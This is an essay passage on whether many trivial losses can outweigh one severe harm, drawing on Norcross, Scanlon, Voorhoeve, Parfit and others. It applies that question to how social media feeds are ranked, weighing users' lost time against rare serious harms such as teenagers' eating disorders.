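Suppose instead that a change to a feed wastes one second, once, for each of a billion people. The total is about 32 years, but nobody loses more than a second. Can such a total outweigh a terrible harm to one person?

Norcross thinks many trivial losses can amount to a serious wrong if enough people suffer them. He starts with the claim that one person's mild ankle sprain is not worse than mild headaches for billions of people. Some number of headaches must therefore outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, enough broken ankles outweigh something worse, and so on up to death. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C, so he concludes that enough headaches are worse than a death.

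He adds that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet few people believe the government is obliged to impose one.

In his 2007 post *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a more extreme version, a choice between torturing one person for 50 years and having 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye. (3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s.) Yudkowsky prefers the torture. So does the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026). The post's argument starts with one person boiled in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit. It would surely be worse to boil 100 people at 199.99 degrees, and worse still to boil 10,000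 at 199.98. If we keep lowering the temperature and adding people in this way, we end up with a crowd in mildly uncomfortable water, and this outcome is worse than boiling the one person.

A commenter on the post objects that pain doesn't add up. A trillion radio waves can't knock an electron loose as one gamma ray can, and a trillion specks of dust will never activate the brain circuits that produce agony. That is true, but the argument is only that the total is worse, not that anyone with a speck in the eye is in agony. To defeat it, the commenter would have to find two pains, one very slightly milder than the other, such that no number of the milder pains could outweigh one of the worse. It is hard to believe that such a pair exists, because a person with either pain would suffer almost equally.

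A more practical weakness is that the argument requires far more people than exist. At a hundredth of a degree per step, cooling the water to 110 degrees takes 9,000 steps, and the number of people involved grows to a 1 followed by 18,000 zeros. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a *billion* trivial losses outweigh one person's torture.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that one person's death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a whole day. His first step is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. His second is that it is better for five million people to each run that risk than to each have the headache, because many people would take such a small risk to avoid it. Michael Otsuka would reject the first step, because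 he thinks many people's small risks of death don't add up to outweigh a serious harm that is certain to befall one person.

### The man in the transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example on the other side, quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Equipment in a television station has fallen on a man named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people would agree, although his tone suggests he is partly joking.

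Scanlon argues that an objection to a moral rule must come from one person's point of view. No viewer's missed 15 minutes compares with an hour of electric shocks, and the viewers can't combine their complaints. The main objection is that if harms never add up across people, a rescuer would have to save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis, which few people accept. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objects that Scanlon's restriction could also lead to fewer lives saved. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that refusing to add harms across people amounts to refusing to care about more than one person at a time. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, reports that Scanlon later wrote that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem.

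Scanlon also proposed a compromise, in which the number of people harmed counts if the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Voorhoeve developed this into a rule in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Everyone who would benefit from help has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. The rescuer then adds up the claims that count and helps the side with the larger total.

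Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, decides which claims count by asking whether one could sympathize with a person who wanted to put her own claim first. One could sympathize with someone who wanted to escape paralysis even if a stranger would die as a result, but not if she wanted only to be rid of a headache.

This rule fits common judgments better than always adding or never adding, but it can rank options in a circle. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, thinks Voorhoeve hasn't solved this problem. Suppose ten severe disabilities outweigh one death, and ten mild disabilities outweigh one severe one, but mild disabilities don't count at all against a death. Then a hundred mild disabilities outweigh ten severe ones, which outweigh the death, which outweighs the hundred mild ones, so whichever group a rescuer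 helps, another group should have come first.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds the replies to that objection convincing but raises another. In his example, one side has one dying person and the other has ten people facing severe disability, and the rule favors the ten. Ten people facing mild disability are then added to each side. On one reading of the rule, those added to the dying person's side count, because the most serious harm on the other side is severe disability, while those added to the other side don't, because the harm opposing them is a death. Adding identical people to both sides can therefore reverse the decision. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the rule against Tomlin, but Tomlin's objection matters for feeds, because a new ranking typically helps a few people a great deal and many others a little.

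Under Voorhoeve's rule, the way a loss is distributed matters as well as the total. If an evaluator considers only tonight's ten minutes, they never count against a serious injury. But if the claim covers everything one person stands to lose, 2,400 hours might count. If 8.6 million people each lost one second, the total would be the same, but none of their claims would count.

### One company or many hands

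Some harms arise because many people each contribute a little. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called these accumulative harms, and air pollution is the usual example. Derek Parfit describes fishermen who each take a few too many fish from a lake. Each man's extra catch has only a trivial effect on any other fisherman, but together the extra catches leave their families hungry.

In 1984 Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Parfit (1988) withdrew this answer in a draft, *What We Together Do*, writing that "the mistake was mine." The alternative, adding up the small effects of each person's own act, is also disputed. In Parfit's example of a Single Torturer, a man comes to work alone, finds the victims already in pain from natural causes, and turns each switch once. Parfit was inclined to think the man acts wrongly but knew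 many people who disagreed.

A company that runs a feed has a weaker excuse than a fisherman or the Single Torturer, because it affects every user every day. Like the torturers in the Bad Old Days, it produces the whole series of small effects on each person, so it can be blamed without counting what others do. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone about to inflict a negligible harm on each of a great many people could, in some cases, be liable to be killed to defend those people. Few people would go that far, and no similar conclusion follows for a company whose service also helps its users.

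Responsibility can still be unclear within a company. If 20 teams each launch a change that does a tiny amount of harm, each team is in the fisherman's position, although the executives who set the launch rule are not. A company could also argue that its users would lose the same ten minutes elsewhere, since people who left Instagram in the deactivation experiment moved all the freed time to other apps. Parfit's 1984 book has a similar case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but it would be absurd to excuse them both. The company's excuse is weaker than the shooters', since it could have offered its users a better feed to stay on.

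Blame also depends on what a company knows. In Parfit's account, the torturers act wrongly partly because they know the combined effect of their acts. A company that has never measured the effect on its users has some excuse, but a weaker one if it could run a long-run holdout and chooses not to.

### Consent, benefits and paternalism

A company could defend itself by saying that its users agreed to the terms, get a valuable free service and can leave at any time. Norcross considers similar defenses of high speed limits and finds that none of them covers every victim. Elections don't show that everyone agreed to the limits, since only about 39% of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections. Some people who die from traffic pollution never go near a car, and many drivers have no other way to reach a grocery store or a doctor.

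Similar gaps exist for feeds. Children can't give full consent, and people who never joined a service can lose out because their friends did. A user can agree to a ranking without knowing what it does, and participants in the study of X's feed thought the feed suited their values better than it did. But these defenses apply well to some people. If an adult understands how the feed works, enjoys it and could easily leave, her choice to stay is a good reason to think the company isn't wronging her.

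A large overall benefit may not excuse a small loss. If a shop sells a customer a coat she loves but gives her a dollar too little in change, she has still lost a dollar that was hers. A company that runs a feed would say it is more like a shop that could have sold the coat for a dollar less. That shop owes her nothing, and perhaps the company doesn't owe its users the best feed it could build.

This objection is especially hard to answer in cases of low-grade misoptimization, which can affect users who are still better off than they would be with no feed. Parfit's way of counting harm doesn't distinguish between making someone worse off and failing to make her better off. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, because serious injuries prevent people from pursuing their own aims. On that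 view, a feed that gives its users +2 when it could have given them +10 usually does them no serious wrong. This defense is weaker if a company keeps people scrolling after they want to stop, because it is then interfering with their aims.

The remedy could be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. A company has to put posts in some order, so changing the order doesn't by itself override anyone's choice. But if its staff remove gossip because they think users should prefer documentaries, they are being paternalistic. They may also be wrong about what is good for people, as the trial of the toxicity filter suggests.

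People also differ in whether they want to use their phones less. In the 2020 experiment on phone use, about as many participants wanted no change as wanted to cut down substantially. A compulsory limit would help some of those who wanted to cut down while making things worse for those who didn't. Time limits that people set for themselves, as in that experiment, avoid this problem. A new default that users can easily reverse is somewhat more intrusive but still leaves the choice to them. Adopting a new ranking is also hard to call paternalistic if users prefer it after trying both it and the old one.

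### Weighing trivial losses against rare, severe ones

Suppose a company has one team of engineers to spare. The team could prevent ten teenagers a year from ending up in the hospital with eating disorders that the feed has made worse, or it could give a billion users back some time they regret losing. The table shows which group each view would help:

| View | If each user gets back one minute a year | If each user gets back ten minutes a day for forty years |
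|---|---|---|
| Add up all losses | Depends on how bad the lost minutes are | The billion users |
| Never add across people | The teenagers | The teenagers |
| Add only losses close enough in size | The teenagers | The billion users, if 2,400 hours is close enough to the illness |

A billion minutes is about 1,900 years, so someone who adds up all the losses could favor the users even in the first case, though ten severe illnesses could still be worse than 1,900 years of mild waste. Someone who never adds would help a single teenager over a billion users who each stood to lose 2,400 hours, which is hard to accept. The compromise avoids both extremes but relies on a judgment about what is "close enough," and people who accept Voorhoeve's rule could reasonably disagree about whether 2,400 hours qualifies.

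The choice changes again if nobody knows in advance who will become ill. If ten cases a year are spread evenly over a billion people, each person faces an annual risk of one in 100 million. People routinely take larger risks to save ten minutes, so a user who thought only of herself might prefer to save the time. Norcross would accept her reasoning, but Otsuka's position gives some reason to resist it. In practice, the risk isn't spread evenly. If all ten cases come from 100,000 teenagers who already have early symptoms, each faces an annual risk of one in 10,000, which gives them a much stronger claim to the engineers' time than the average user has.

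Most decisions about a ranking don't require weighing many trivial losses against a severe harm. When Google halved its ads on mobile searches, for example, the change didn't severely harm anyone. If each shareholder loses less from a change like that than each user gains, even someone who never adds up losses across people should favor it. But if 50 employees would lose their jobs, that person would give them priority over a billion users who each lose a few seconds, and so would someone who follows Voorhoeve's rule.
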